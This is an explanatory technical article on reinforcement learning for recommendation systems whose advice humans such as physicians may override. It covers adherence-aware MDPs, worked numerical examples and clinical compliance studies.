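# Reinforcement Learning When a Human May Not Take the Recommended Action

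## The gap between the recommended action and the action taken

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by taking actions and observing the rewards that follow. In the textbook setting, whatever action the program picks is carried out. In many working systems, however, a person decides whether to follow the program's recommendation. A driver may take a different route from the one a navigation app proposes, and a manager may change the order quantity that inventory software suggests. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri, in *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, treat such cases as one problem, in which the algorithm chooses only what to recommend and the human chooses what to do. Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*,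 add the examples of a car's suggested acceleration, a thermostat setting and the volume of water for a field.

The gap complicates planning because a plan that is best when someone follows every step can be a bad one when they follow only most of the steps. It also complicates learning because the data show the consequences of what the person did, which may be a poor guide to how good the advice was.

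### One pass through the loop

Take insulin dosing on a hospital ward. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built a learner for inpatients from the records of 12,981 people, dividing each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime. The learner reads the patient's current state: recent glucose readings, laboratory results, diagnoses, the insulin already given. It recommends a dose. The physician looks at the number and either prescribes it or prescribes what they would have prescribed anyway. The patient's glucose then rises or falls, and the learner receives a new state along with a reward that tracks how well glucose stays in a target range. Then the next pass begins. (In this system the trial and error took place earlier, against a simulated patient fitted to the hospital records. Physicians came in once the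 system reached the ward.)

The dose on the screen is the *recommended action*, and the dose in the syringe is the *implemented action*. An *override* is an implemented action that differs from the recommended one. Blood sugar does not respond to a number on a screen, and McLaughlin and Sinchaisri make this a formal condition, the exclusion restriction: a recommendation can affect the environment only through what the human does. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, write the sequence as a chain, which in slightly different notation reads

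$$s_t \;\to\; a_t^{\text{rec}} \;\to\; a_t^{\text{imp}} \;\to\; s_{t+1}$$

The last arrow starts from the implemented action.

How often the action taken matches the recommended one depends heavily on the setting. In Wang and colleagues' trial, with 16 patients, physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 149 adults in which physicians reviewed each day's doses on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760. Agreement was much lower in a sepsis study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), which gave 24 intensive-care clinicians advice from the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learner that chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The clinicians chose the same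 treatment as the system about 42% of the time. The researchers had picked cases where the system departed from usual practice, so that figure is weak evidence of how often clinicians would agree with it in ordinary ward use.

### The standard definitions

The usual model of the environment is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, rewards $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects what happens next, such as last night's long-acting insulin.

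A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The *return* adds up the rewards along a whole course of events:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. The learner looks for a policy with the highest expected return. Some models, including those of Chen and colleagues and of McLaughlin and Sinchaisri, run for a fixed number of steps and leave $\gamma$ out.

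The *value function* is the expected return from a given state onwards, if policy $\pi$ makes all the choices:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The *action value*, written $Q$, is the expected return from taking a particular action once and following $\pi$ after that:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

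For the insulin learner, $V$ is the value of the patient's situation and $Q$ is the value of giving a particular dose in that situation. If the learner had the $Q$ values of the best possible policy, it would only have to pick the dose with the highest value each time.

It does not know them at the start, and it usually does not know $P$ either. *Q-learning* is a way of estimating the best $Q$ values from experience alone. The learner keeps a table of guesses, and after each step from $s$ to $s'$ it corrects one entry:

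$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the fraction of this difference that is added to the estimate. Suppose the old estimate for a dose is 5, the reward is 1, the best next action has a value of 6, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The reward plus the discounted value is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$, so the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, to 5.14.

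The rule assumes in two places that the learner controls which action is taken. First, it credits the outcome to the recommended action $a$, even if the human did something else. If the learner recommended 10 units and the physician gave 8, the reward belongs to 8, and crediting it to 10 makes the table's entry for 10 wrong. Second, it takes the maximum over $a'$, which assumes that the best next action will be taken. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) proposes a modified rule that reduces to the standard one exactly when the human always follows the advice.

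### Adherence and the effective policy

To bring the human in, the models need a description of what the person does when left alone and of how often advice changes it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, give the simplest one. The *baseline policy* $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is how the human would act without advice, which in medicine means the current standard of care. The *adherence probability* $\theta$ is the probability that the human follows the recommendation instead of the baseline. The *effective policy*, the one that results in practice, mixes the two:

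$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\, \pi_{\text{rec}} + (1-\theta)\, \pi_{\text{base}}$$

Suppose the learner recommends 10 units, the physician usually gives 8, and $\theta = 0.8$. The patient then gets 10 units 80% of the time and 8 units otherwise. The recommendations have no effect when $\theta = 0$, and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning when $\theta = 1$.

The rate at which people and machine agree can exceed $\theta$, because the baseline sometimes produces the recommended action on its own. Under the mixture, the chance of a match is $\theta + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a^{\text{rec}} \mid s)$. In the sepsis study, clinicians matched the AI's advice 42% of the time when they saw it, and the same clinicians matched it 33% of the time when they didn't. These rates give a $\theta$ of roughly 0.13, so on this reading the advice itself determined about one decision in eight. The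 insulin trials report no such baseline, and Wang and colleagues trained their policy partly to imitate clinicians, so some of the 90.2% agreement probably comes from doses the physicians would have chosen anyway.

Chen and colleagues define adherence slightly differently. Their $\theta(s,a)$ is the total probability that the human takes the advised action, including when the human would have taken it anyway. The remaining probability is divided among the other actions in proportion to their baseline probabilities. Unlike the mixture formula, this definition allows recommending $a$ to make it less likely, which happens when $\theta(s,a)$ is lower than the baseline probability of $a$.

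Their $\theta$ is also an *adherence function*, since it varies with the state and the recommended action. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri let it depend on the history as well, and on the action the person already had in mind. This flexibility is useful because people may follow recommendations more often for some decisions than for others, and a single adherence rate would hide the difference. In a home-care study of insulin dosing, *Effects of a Digital Decision Support System on Diabetes Management*, physicians set the initial dose themselves in 8 of 9 cases, while nurses followed 95.8% of the later adjustments to the basal dose. Hospital nurses in *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart* accepted 99.5% of basal dose suggestions and 85.0% of suggestions for bolus doses, which cover meals.

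Even an adherence function allows only two outcomes, in which the person either follows the recommendation or takes their baseline action. Half of the clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study engaged in what the researchers call negotiation. They accepted the fluids but refused the vasopressor, or agreed with the vasopressor but delayed it for a few hours. Ma and colleagues' model can represent this behavior because it has no baseline action and lets the implemented action follow any probability distribution that depends on the recommendation and the context. As a result, the learner has much more to estimate.

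### Why people deviate

None of these formulas includes the human's reason for deviating from the recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet acknowledge that the algorithm cannot observe this reason, so the deviation appears random to it. The reasons still matter because they affect whether an override helps or hurts.

Distrust is the most studied cause of this gap. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast outcomes such as the success of business-school students, then choose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. But a meta-analysis of 163 studies, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), found that people preferred AI when they thought it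 was more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. Medical diagnosis tends to call for personal treatment.

Sometimes the person knows something the algorithm does not. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where software chose box sizes without accounting for items that fold or compress, and workers used smaller boxes. One intensive-care clinician in the sepsis study went straight to fluids because the patient was young and had no heart problems.

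The human's goal can also differ from the one the algorithm optimizes. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers whose choice to follow or override an algorithm reveals how skilled they are. Low-skill workers would do better to follow it, but they sometimes override it to protect their reputations.

And following advice can take effort. The Alibaba researchers suspected that workers who switched to *larger* boxes were saving themselves some careful packing.

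### Three ways to respond

A designer can try to raise adherence. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an algorithm more if they can modify its output, even slightly. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled experiments on such interventions and list, as one of the most promising, telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. This approach leaves the advice unchanged and tries to change the person's behaviour to serve the designer's objective. Its value depends on the quality of the advice, and changing behaviour can be hard. Explanations led the sepsis clinicians to rate the AI as more useful, but they agreed with it about as often as before.

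Another option is to take adherence as given and change the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet state that they do not aim to raise adherence. They look for the recommendations that maximise the expected return of the *effective* policy, and Faros and colleagues do the same when $\theta$ is unknown. The usual reward function now scores the joint result of the learner's advice and the human's response. Suppose a drug works well only with close monitoring the next day, and monitoring on the ward often lapses. A learner that assumes full adherence recommends the drug along with the monitoring, while one that allows for the lapses may recommend a safer drug with less potential benefit. The recommendations are computed using a *surrogate MDP*, whose actions are recommendations and whose transitions and rewards already include the human's response.

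The learner can also give advice only when it matters. Chen and colleagues add an option to withhold advice, in which case the human follows the baseline policy. In one version, they also subtract a fixed penalty $\beta$ from the reward each time the learner gives advice, on the grounds that constant advice annoys a driver or a game player. The penalty therefore represents the human's preferences about being advised, though only as a single number.

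Most of these models assume that the human and the learner share an objective. Faros and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption by using one reward function for everything, as do Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also analyse a human who picks the least helpful moments to comply, as a cautious way to model conflicting goals. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri instead assign the reward to the algorithm and describe the design task as a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for getting someone with their own preferences to act on your behalf.

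Planning around overrides generally serves the patient if the reward is right. But the reward may leave out something the physician cares about, such as the danger of a night-time low in a frail patient. The override may then be the only correction the system receives, yet a learner built on the mixture formula will count it toward $1-\theta$ and choose its next recommendation to limit the resulting loss of reward.

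## Computing the best advice when the adherence probability is known

When the designer already knows the rewards, the transition probabilities, the person's baseline policy and how often they follow advice, nothing is left to learn, and choosing recommendations becomes a planning problem. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, whose paper appeared in *Management Science* in January 2026, call this problem the *adherence-aware MDP*. It is no harder to solve than an ordinary MDP. The best advice is sometimes to carry on as usual, even when a better plan exists and the person follows most recommendations.

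### The planning equation

Write $R(\pi)$ for the expected return from the starting state under policy $\pi$. The aim is to choose $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ so that $R(\pi_{\text{eff}})$ is as large as possible, where $\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{rec}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$ as before. Let $V_\theta(s)$ be the best return the pair can get from state $s$ onwards, and let

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\theta(s')$$

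be the value of the person actually taking action $a$ in state $s$, with the usual mixture of advice and habit afterwards. Then

$$V_\theta(s) = \max_{a}\left\{\theta\, Q_\theta(s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{base}}(a' \mid s)\, Q_\theta(s,a')\right\}$$

This is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The person takes the recommended action $a$ with probability $\theta$ and otherwise takes an action $a'$ from the baseline.

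The recommendation $a$ appears only in the first term inside the braces. The second term is the same whatever the learner recommends, so for any $\theta$ above zero the best recommendation is the action with the highest $Q_\theta(s,a)$. In other words, the chance that the person ignores *this* recommendation has no bearing on what to recommend now. If they ignore it, its content made no difference, so the learner may as well choose as if they will follow it. What matters is the chance that they ignore *later* recommendations, which enters through $V_\theta(s')$. (This relies on $\theta$ being the same for every action the learner could recommend.)

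The same equation can be rearranged into an ordinary MDP. Let $P_{\text{base}}(s' \mid s)$ and $r_{\text{base}}(s)$ be the transition probabilities and the expected reward when the person follows the baseline. Then define

$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \theta\, P(s' \mid s,a) + (1-\theta)\, P_{\text{base}}(s' \mid s)$$

$$r'(s,a) = \theta\, r(s,a) + (1-\theta)\, r_{\text{base}}(s)$$

These are the transitions and rewards of the surrogate MDP. Substituting $P'$ and $r'$ turns the Bellman equation into the standard one:

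$$V_\theta(s) = \max_a \left\{ r'(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\theta(s') \right\}$$

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet take the term "surrogate MDP" from work by Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019) on learners that explore by sometimes taking a random action. In that work, the exploration policy corresponds to the baseline and the exploration rate corresponds to $1-\theta$. A designer can tune the exploration rate but not $\theta$, which comes from the person.

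Any method that solves ordinary MDPs now applies. *Value iteration* starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly replaces the values with those given by the right-hand side of the equation. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to the unique solution. If the planner stops once no value changes by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$ in a sweep, the return from the resulting recommendations is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of sweeps grows with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. Linear programming also works, with one variable per state and one constraint per state-action pair.

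The learner never needs to randomise its advice, because the value of a random recommendation is a weighted average of the values of the individual recommendations and cannot exceed the largest of them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that advice based on the whole history does no better than advice based on the current state. The learner can therefore recommend one fixed dose to a physician for each patient state, although the doses patients receive will still vary because the physician sometimes overrides the recommendation.

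If adherence differs between states, $\theta_s$ replaces $\theta$ in the equation for state $s$, and the rest of the method stays the same. If the designer has only an estimate of the baseline policy from limited records, they can choose the advice that performs best under the worst baseline in a set around that estimate. This problem can also be solved efficiently if the set is convex, has a standard mathematical form and limits the baseline separately in each state.

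### A five-state example

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet illustrate the model with a small problem. The person starts in State 1 and can move to State 2 or State 3. From either, they can move to State 4 or State 5, where they stay forever. The reward depends only on the current state: 0.1 in State 2, 1 per step in State 4, and 0 in the other states.

Without advice, the person goes from State 1 to State 3 to State 4. If they were ever in State 2, they would go to State 5, but this bad habit has no effect because they never visit State 2. In medicine, State 2 could be a new treatment that the practitioner is not used to prescribing, like the drug in the previous section that works well only with monitoring the next day.

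With $\gamma = 0.5$, the baseline's reward of 1 per step from the third step onwards is worth $0.5^2 \times 2 = 0.5$. The route through State 2 to State 4 collects an extra 0.1 on the second step, so an ordinary planner recommends it because it is worth 0.55 if the person follows it all the way.

Now let $\theta = 0.7$ and solve the surrogate MDP backwards.

- State 4 is worth 2 and State 5 is worth 0.
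- State 3 is worth $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, because advice and habit both lead to State 4.
- In State 2 the learner recommends State 4, but the person goes there only 70% of the time. State 2 is therefore worth $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 2 = 0.8$.
- In State 1, recommending State 2 gives $0.5 \times (0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 1) = 0.43$. Recommending State 3 gives $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.

So the best advice is the baseline. With full adherence, State 2 would be worth 1.1, more than State 3, but at $\theta = 0.7$ too many of the people who entered it would fall back on the bad habit.

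The same calculation gives the breakpoint. At adherence $\theta$, State 2 is worth $0.1 + \theta$ and State 3 is worth 1, so the route through State 2 becomes the best advice at $\theta = 0.9$. For a general discount factor the breakpoint is $1 - 0.1(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about 0.999, so State 3 is the better advice even for a human who lapses only once in a hundred times.

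A different number, 0.95, also appears in the paper's treatment of this example, and it is easy to mistake for the breakpoint. It belongs to a slightly different recommendation policy, which also sends people from State 1 to State 2 to State 4 but recommends State *5* to anyone who ends up in State 3. With full adherence nobody reaches State 3, so this bad recommendation costs nothing and the policy still earns 0.55. With partial adherence some people do reach State 3, and the advice there leads them into the trap. The return of this policy is

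$$R(\pi_{\text{eff}}) = 0.5 + \theta(\theta - 0.95)$$

which beats the baseline only above $\theta = 0.95$. If the learner recommends State 4 from State 3 instead, the return is $0.5 + 0.5\,\theta(\theta - 0.9)$. The table compares them.

| Adherence $\theta$ | Recommend the baseline | Route through State 2, with State 5 recommended from State 3 | Route through State 2, with State 4 recommended from State 3 |
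|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.430 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

At $\theta = 0.7$, the policy with the bad recommendation loses 0.175 relative to the baseline, and 0.105 of that comes from the advice in State 3. A plan can be optimal from its starting state and still give bad advice in states that are never reached when people follow it. That advice matters once people deviate. Value iteration avoids this problem because it computes the best action in every state, but a method based only on the return from the starting state may not.

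The example also shows that a mixture of two policies can perform worse than either one. The policy with the bad recommendation earns 0.55 and the baseline earns 0.5, but mixing them in roughly equal parts earns about 0.27.

### How the best advice changes with adherence

The loss from ignoring deviations has no upper limit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that for any $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1 and any number $M$, there is an MDP in which the ordinary optimal plan, followed with probability $\theta$, returns at least $M$ less than the baseline. Their proof uses the five states above and lets $\gamma$ approach 1. The total reward lost by a person stuck in State 5 then grows without limit, while the gain from passing through State 2 never exceeds 0.1.

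"No upper limit" refers to the absolute loss. With $\theta = 0.95$ and sensible advice in State 3, the plan loses about 4.6 against a baseline return of 98 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and about 47 against 998 at $\gamma = 0.999$. The proportional loss stays just under 5%. A larger proportional loss would require a worse trap, such as one with a heavy penalty in State 5 instead of a reward of zero.

Under optimal advice, the return $R(\pi_{\text{eff}})$ never falls as the adherence probability $\theta$ rises. Suppose $\pi$ is the best advice for someone with $\theta = 0.6$, and a second person has the same baseline but $\theta = 0.8$. The learner can recommend $\pi$'s action to the second person three quarters of the time and the baseline action the rest of the time. The second person then follows $\pi$ with probability $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$ and the baseline otherwise, just as the first person does,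 so the learner can do at least as well with the more adherent person. The learner can also recommend the baseline action every time, so optimal advice never does worse than no advice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conclude that raising adherence is always beneficial. This is true in their model, which assumes that the learner has the right rewards and transition probabilities and has already adjusted its advice to $\theta$. The result doesn't apply to a fixed plan, as the table shows, or to a plan built on the wrong rewards.

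The best advice changes in jumps as $\theta$ changes. The return of any deterministic recommendation policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\theta$, and so is the difference between the returns of two such policies. Unless that difference is zero everywhere, it can change sign only finitely many times. Because there are also only finitely many deterministic policies, the range from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. The ordinary optimal plan is still the best advice in the last interval, which ends at $\theta = 1$. A designer who knows the breakpoints needs to know only which interval $\theta$ falls in to choose the best advice.

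If the baseline is the best advice at some level of adherence, it is also the best at every lower level. This follows from the previous result. The optimal return can't rise as $\theta$ falls, and it can't drop below the baseline's return, so it stays equal to that return.

The paper's further claim that the baseline is always optimal advice when $\theta$ is close enough to zero is too strong. Suppose a physician makes a single dosing decision with no later consequences, usually gives 8 units, and would do better with 10. Then 10 units is the best recommendation at any $\theta$ above zero. At exactly zero, all recommendations are equally good because nobody follows them, but this is little help in deciding what to recommend to someone who follows one in a hundred.

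The rule of picking the highest $Q_\theta(s,a)$ better describes the best advice when $\theta$ is very small. Someone who follows one recommendation will then almost certainly ignore the next few, so the value of any future state is close to its value under the baseline. The best advice is therefore the action that helps most if the person takes it once and then returns to the baseline. As $\theta$ rises, the learner can rely on the person following longer sequences of recommendations. In the five-state example, the best advice is to keep to the baseline for $\theta$ up to 0.9, because the improvement takes two steps in a row and taking only the first is harmful.

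For the same reason, a designer can ignore deviations when choosing the advice if the action affects the immediate reward but not the next state. The advice then doesn't rely on a sequence of actions, so the best recommendation is the action with the highest immediate reward, whatever $\theta$ and the baseline are. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the example of patients who arrive independently, where treating one patient has no effect on the next. Partial adherence still lowers the return in such cases.

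A similar result holds for single states. If the baseline already achieves the best possible value from some state onwards, the learner can recommend the baseline action there at every level of adherence. A baseline that chooses well in that state but badly later doesn't meet this condition.

The paper derives a simple bound on how much a given policy loses compared with the best advice at the same $\theta$, but the bound is very loose. For two deterministic policies that differ in at least one state, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\theta = 0.5$, it allows a loss of up to 100 times the largest state value under the best advice. Computing the two returns directly is far more informative.

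### When a mixture beats both policies

Partial adherence can also improve the result. If the reward in State 5 of the five-state example changes from 0 to 2 per step, State 5 becomes the best place to end up. By habit, the person still goes from State 1 to 3 to 4, and would move from State 2 to State 5. The learner still recommends going from State 1 to 2 to 4, and recommends State 5 to anyone in State 3.

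With $\gamma = 0.5$ the baseline alone still earns 0.5 and the recommended route alone still earns 0.55. Neither ever reaches State 5. A person who follows the advice half the time, however, often does. They may follow the advice into State 2 and then move to State 5 out of habit, or go to State 3 out of habit and then follow the advice to State 5. The return is

$$R(\pi_{\text{eff}}) = 0.5 + 0.05\,\theta + \theta(1-\theta)$$

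which comes to 0.775 at $\theta = 0.5$. The mixture beats both policies for every $\theta$ between 0.05 and 1.

This is sometimes called complementarity between human and machine, but here it requires both to be wrong. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that it cannot happen if either policy is optimal, since no mixture can beat an optimal policy. A learner with the correct rewards would recommend going from State 1 to 2 to 5, which earns 1.05 with full adherence. The person in this model has no private information, and their deviations help only by accident.

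The example nevertheless shows how much the monotonicity result depends on good advice. With these recommendations, raising adherence from 0.5 to 1 cuts the return from 0.775 to 0.55. A designer who trusted the learner and pushed for full compliance would lower the return, and couldn't detect the problem from the learner's own calculations if its model of State 5 was wrong.

### Does the person decide afresh each time?

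The mixture formula assumes that a person decides independently each time whether to follow a recommendation. At $\theta = 0.7$, the chance of following two in a row is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. In the five-state example with the original rewards, 49% of people would complete the route through State 2, 21% would start it and end up in the trap, and 30% would never start the route.

Suppose instead that 70% of people always follow the advice and 30% never do. Average adherence is the same, but nobody gets trapped halfway. Recommending the riskier route now earns $0.7 \times 0.55 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.535$ on average, which beats the baseline's 0.5, so it is the right advice. In any MDP with these two types of people, the ordinary optimal plan is the best advice at every $\theta$, because advice affects only those who always follow it.

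Assuming that the operator decides afresh at each step can also make advice look better than it is. Suppose repairing a broken machine earns 10, the operator waits by default, and the software recommends a repair at every step. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\theta = 0.5$. If the operator decides afresh each time, the value satisfies $V = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.9\,V$, which gives about 9.1, because an operator who ignores one recommendation may follow the next. If half of all operators always follow and half never do, the average value is only 5. Assuming fresh draws thus makes plans that need several steps in a row look too risky and repeated reminders look too effective.

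Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that any random pattern of adherence with mean $\theta$ reduces to their model as long as the draws are independent over time. Independence matters because calculating a return involves multiplying the transition probabilities of successive steps, and the expected value of a product equals the product of the expected values when the factors are independent, but not in general. The result still holds if draws are correlated between states at the same moment, because the process is only in one state at a time.

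The paper cites a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) of a rational decision-maker who is trying to work out whether a machine is more accurate than she is. She sees the outcome only when she decides to act, for example by ordering a biopsy, and in some conditions her belief about the machine never settles. This supports the idea that the same person may follow advice in a given state on one occasion and reject it on another. But it doesn't support the assumption that these decisions are independent, since someone who distrusts the machine today will probably still distrust it tomorrow.

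Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also consider a hostile version, in which the person chooses when to follow so as to make the learner's return as *low* as possible, subject to following with probability at least $\theta$ each time. They compare four kinds of consistency in the person's behaviour, for random and hostile adherence alike:

| How adherence can vary | Random | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Over time and between states | Equivalent | Equivalent |
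| Over time, but the same in all states | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Between states, but fixed over time | Unknown | Equivalent |
| Not at all after an initial choice | Unknown | Equivalent |

"Equivalent" means that the best advice from the mixture model is also the best advice here and achieves the same return. The hostile cases all have the same solution because, when the advice is optimal, following it is never worse than falling back on the baseline. The person therefore does the most harm by following it as rarely as possible, with probability exactly $\theta$ every time. The result is the same whether they choose their behaviour before or after the learner commits to its advice. For the same reason, a designer who is unsure of $\theta$ can plan with a lower bound for it.

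The equivalence holds only for optimal advice. For example, when the minimum adherence is 0.2, the flawed policy that recommends State 5 from State 3 returns 0.35 at that minimum. A hostile person limited to one constant level of adherence would do more damage by following the advice more often, at 0.475, which lowers the return to 0.27.

For the two unknown entries, the always-or-never and repair examples rule out a general equivalence with the mixture model, because their returns differ from that model's at the same average adherence. For people who either always or never follow advice, the best advice is the ordinary optimal plan. The paper gives no general method for the other random models with persistent adherence, which it describes as harder to analyse.

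Another small change makes the problem intractable. Suppose the person is willing to change their practice in at most $k$ states, and the learner must compute the worst return its advice could produce. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that no efficient algorithm can approximate this return within a certain constant factor unless P = NP, so even evaluating the advice is hard, before any attempt to improve it. Their mixed-integer program solves the problem exactly, but its running time may grow very quickly with the number of states. A ward that accepts only a few new protocols at once could plausibly have such a limit. The main model is simple partly because it assumes a different kind of human behaviour.

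### How much ignoring deviations costs in simulation

The worst-case results give little information about typical losses, so Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compared the ordinary optimal plan with the best adherence-aware advice on two standard problems from the planning literature, across all values of $\theta$. Each loss below is a percentage of the return from the best advice at the same $\theta$. Both problems use $\gamma = 0.99$.

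The first problem is machine replacement. The machine wears out through eight conditions, the last of which is broken, and two more states represent a normal repair and a long repair. It earns 20 per step while it works, 18 in normal repair, 10 in long repair and nothing when broken. At each step the operator either waits or repairs. With full adherence, the best plan is to wait in the first four conditions and repair from the fifth onwards.

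If the operator's habit is always to wait, this plan loses up to 13.34%. The loss is zero when $\theta$ is at least 0.88 and changes most sharply when $\theta$ is below about 0.2. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, but a likely reason is that a broken machine stays broken until the operator follows a recommendation to repair it. When the operator seldom follows recommendations, it is better to start recommending repairs earlier. With a more sensible baseline, in which the operator waits while the machine works but repairs it once it breaks, the loss is at most about 0.5% when $\theta$ is at least 0.35 and reaches 4.01% when $\theta$ is lower.

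The second problem is a simplified model of drug treatment. A patient moves between five levels of severity and may die, and the practitioner chooses a low, medium or high dose. Higher doses make the patient more likely to improve, but stronger treatment is more invasive, so the reward per step is 20 for a low dose, 15 for a medium dose and 10 for a high dose. The reward after death is 0. The ordinary optimal plan gives a low dose in the two mildest states and a high dose in the other three.

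| Baseline habit | Largest loss from the ordinary plan | Ordinary plan is the best advice for |
|---|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 6.52% | $\theta \geq 0.82$ |
| Always a medium dose | 0.97% | $\theta \geq 0.51$ |
| Always a high dose | close to 0% | $\theta \geq 0.20$ |

The habit of giving a high dose reduces reward in every mild state, but a planner who ignores this habit loses almost no reward. The habit of giving a low dose leaves very ill patients undertreated, and some of them die, which ends all future reward. This fits the theory, in which deviations change the best advice only through their effect on later states. A designer should therefore consider what deviations lead to as well as how often they happen.

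Both problems are small, and the calculations involve no human participants and assume that the mixture model describes the person exactly. The losses therefore measure how much worse a planner performs when it ignores $\theta$ but the rest of its model is correct. They could be larger or smaller if people's adherence persists from one step to the next.

Low adherence is common enough for these losses to matter. The sepsis study in the previous section implied a $\theta$ of roughly 0.13, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time. If $\theta$ were as high as the agreement rates in the insulin trials, around 90% or more, the ordinary plan would be the best advice in every simulation above. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend that designers compute a plan's return over a range of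 adherence levels before deploying it. This takes little extra work once the model exists, and shows whether the plan is safe when people follow it only part of the time.

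## Update rules that account for deviations

Value iteration on the surrogate MDP needs the transition probabilities, which a hospital or shop rarely has. Without them, a learner has to find the same advice from a log of what happened. Q-learning can do this with either its standard update rule or a slightly modified one, depending on whether each row of the log records the action the learner recommended or the action the person took.

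### Two meanings of an action value

An entry $Q(s,a)$ can stand for the value of the person *taking* action $a$, or for the value of *recommending* it. The $Q_\theta$ of the previous section has the former meaning. The value of a recommendation follows from it:

$$Q_{\text{rec}}(s,a) = \theta\, Q_\theta(s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{base}}(a' \mid s)\, Q_\theta(s,a')$$

In the five-state example with $\theta = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the 0.43 found earlier for State 2 is the value of *recommending* it. Going there is worth only 0.40, but three in ten people go to State 3 instead. Going to State 3 and recommending it are both worth 0.50. The states rank the same by either value, because the last term doesn't depend on the recommendation.

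Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, proved this relation for exploring programs, whose random actions correspond to the human's habit. They call a table "surrogate" if it is indexed by the chosen action and "expected" if it is indexed by the action that reaches the environment. An exploring program can observe the result of its own random draw, but when a physician gives the recommended dose, a learner can't determine whether the advice or the habit produced it.

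Indexing by the recommended action makes the human part of the environment. The log has to contain only the state, the recommendation, the reward and the next state, so the learner doesn't need to know $\theta$, the baseline policy or what the person did. Ordinary Q-learning on such a log is Q-learning on the surrogate MDP, so under the usual conditions it finds the best advice for this particular person. It also works for many responses that don't fit the mixture formula, because any pattern of responses that the model of Ma and colleagues allows defines a surrogate MDP, as long as the pattern stays the same over time. For example, it can handle a clinician who accepts the fluids and refuses the vasopressor.

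This qualifies the first section's claim that crediting the reward to a recommended 10 units when the physician gave 8 makes the entry for 10 wrong. The entry is wrong as the value of giving 10 units, but it is right as the value of recommending 10 units to this physician. A designer who confuses the two might use the table to control an automatic pump, which would deliver all 10 units.

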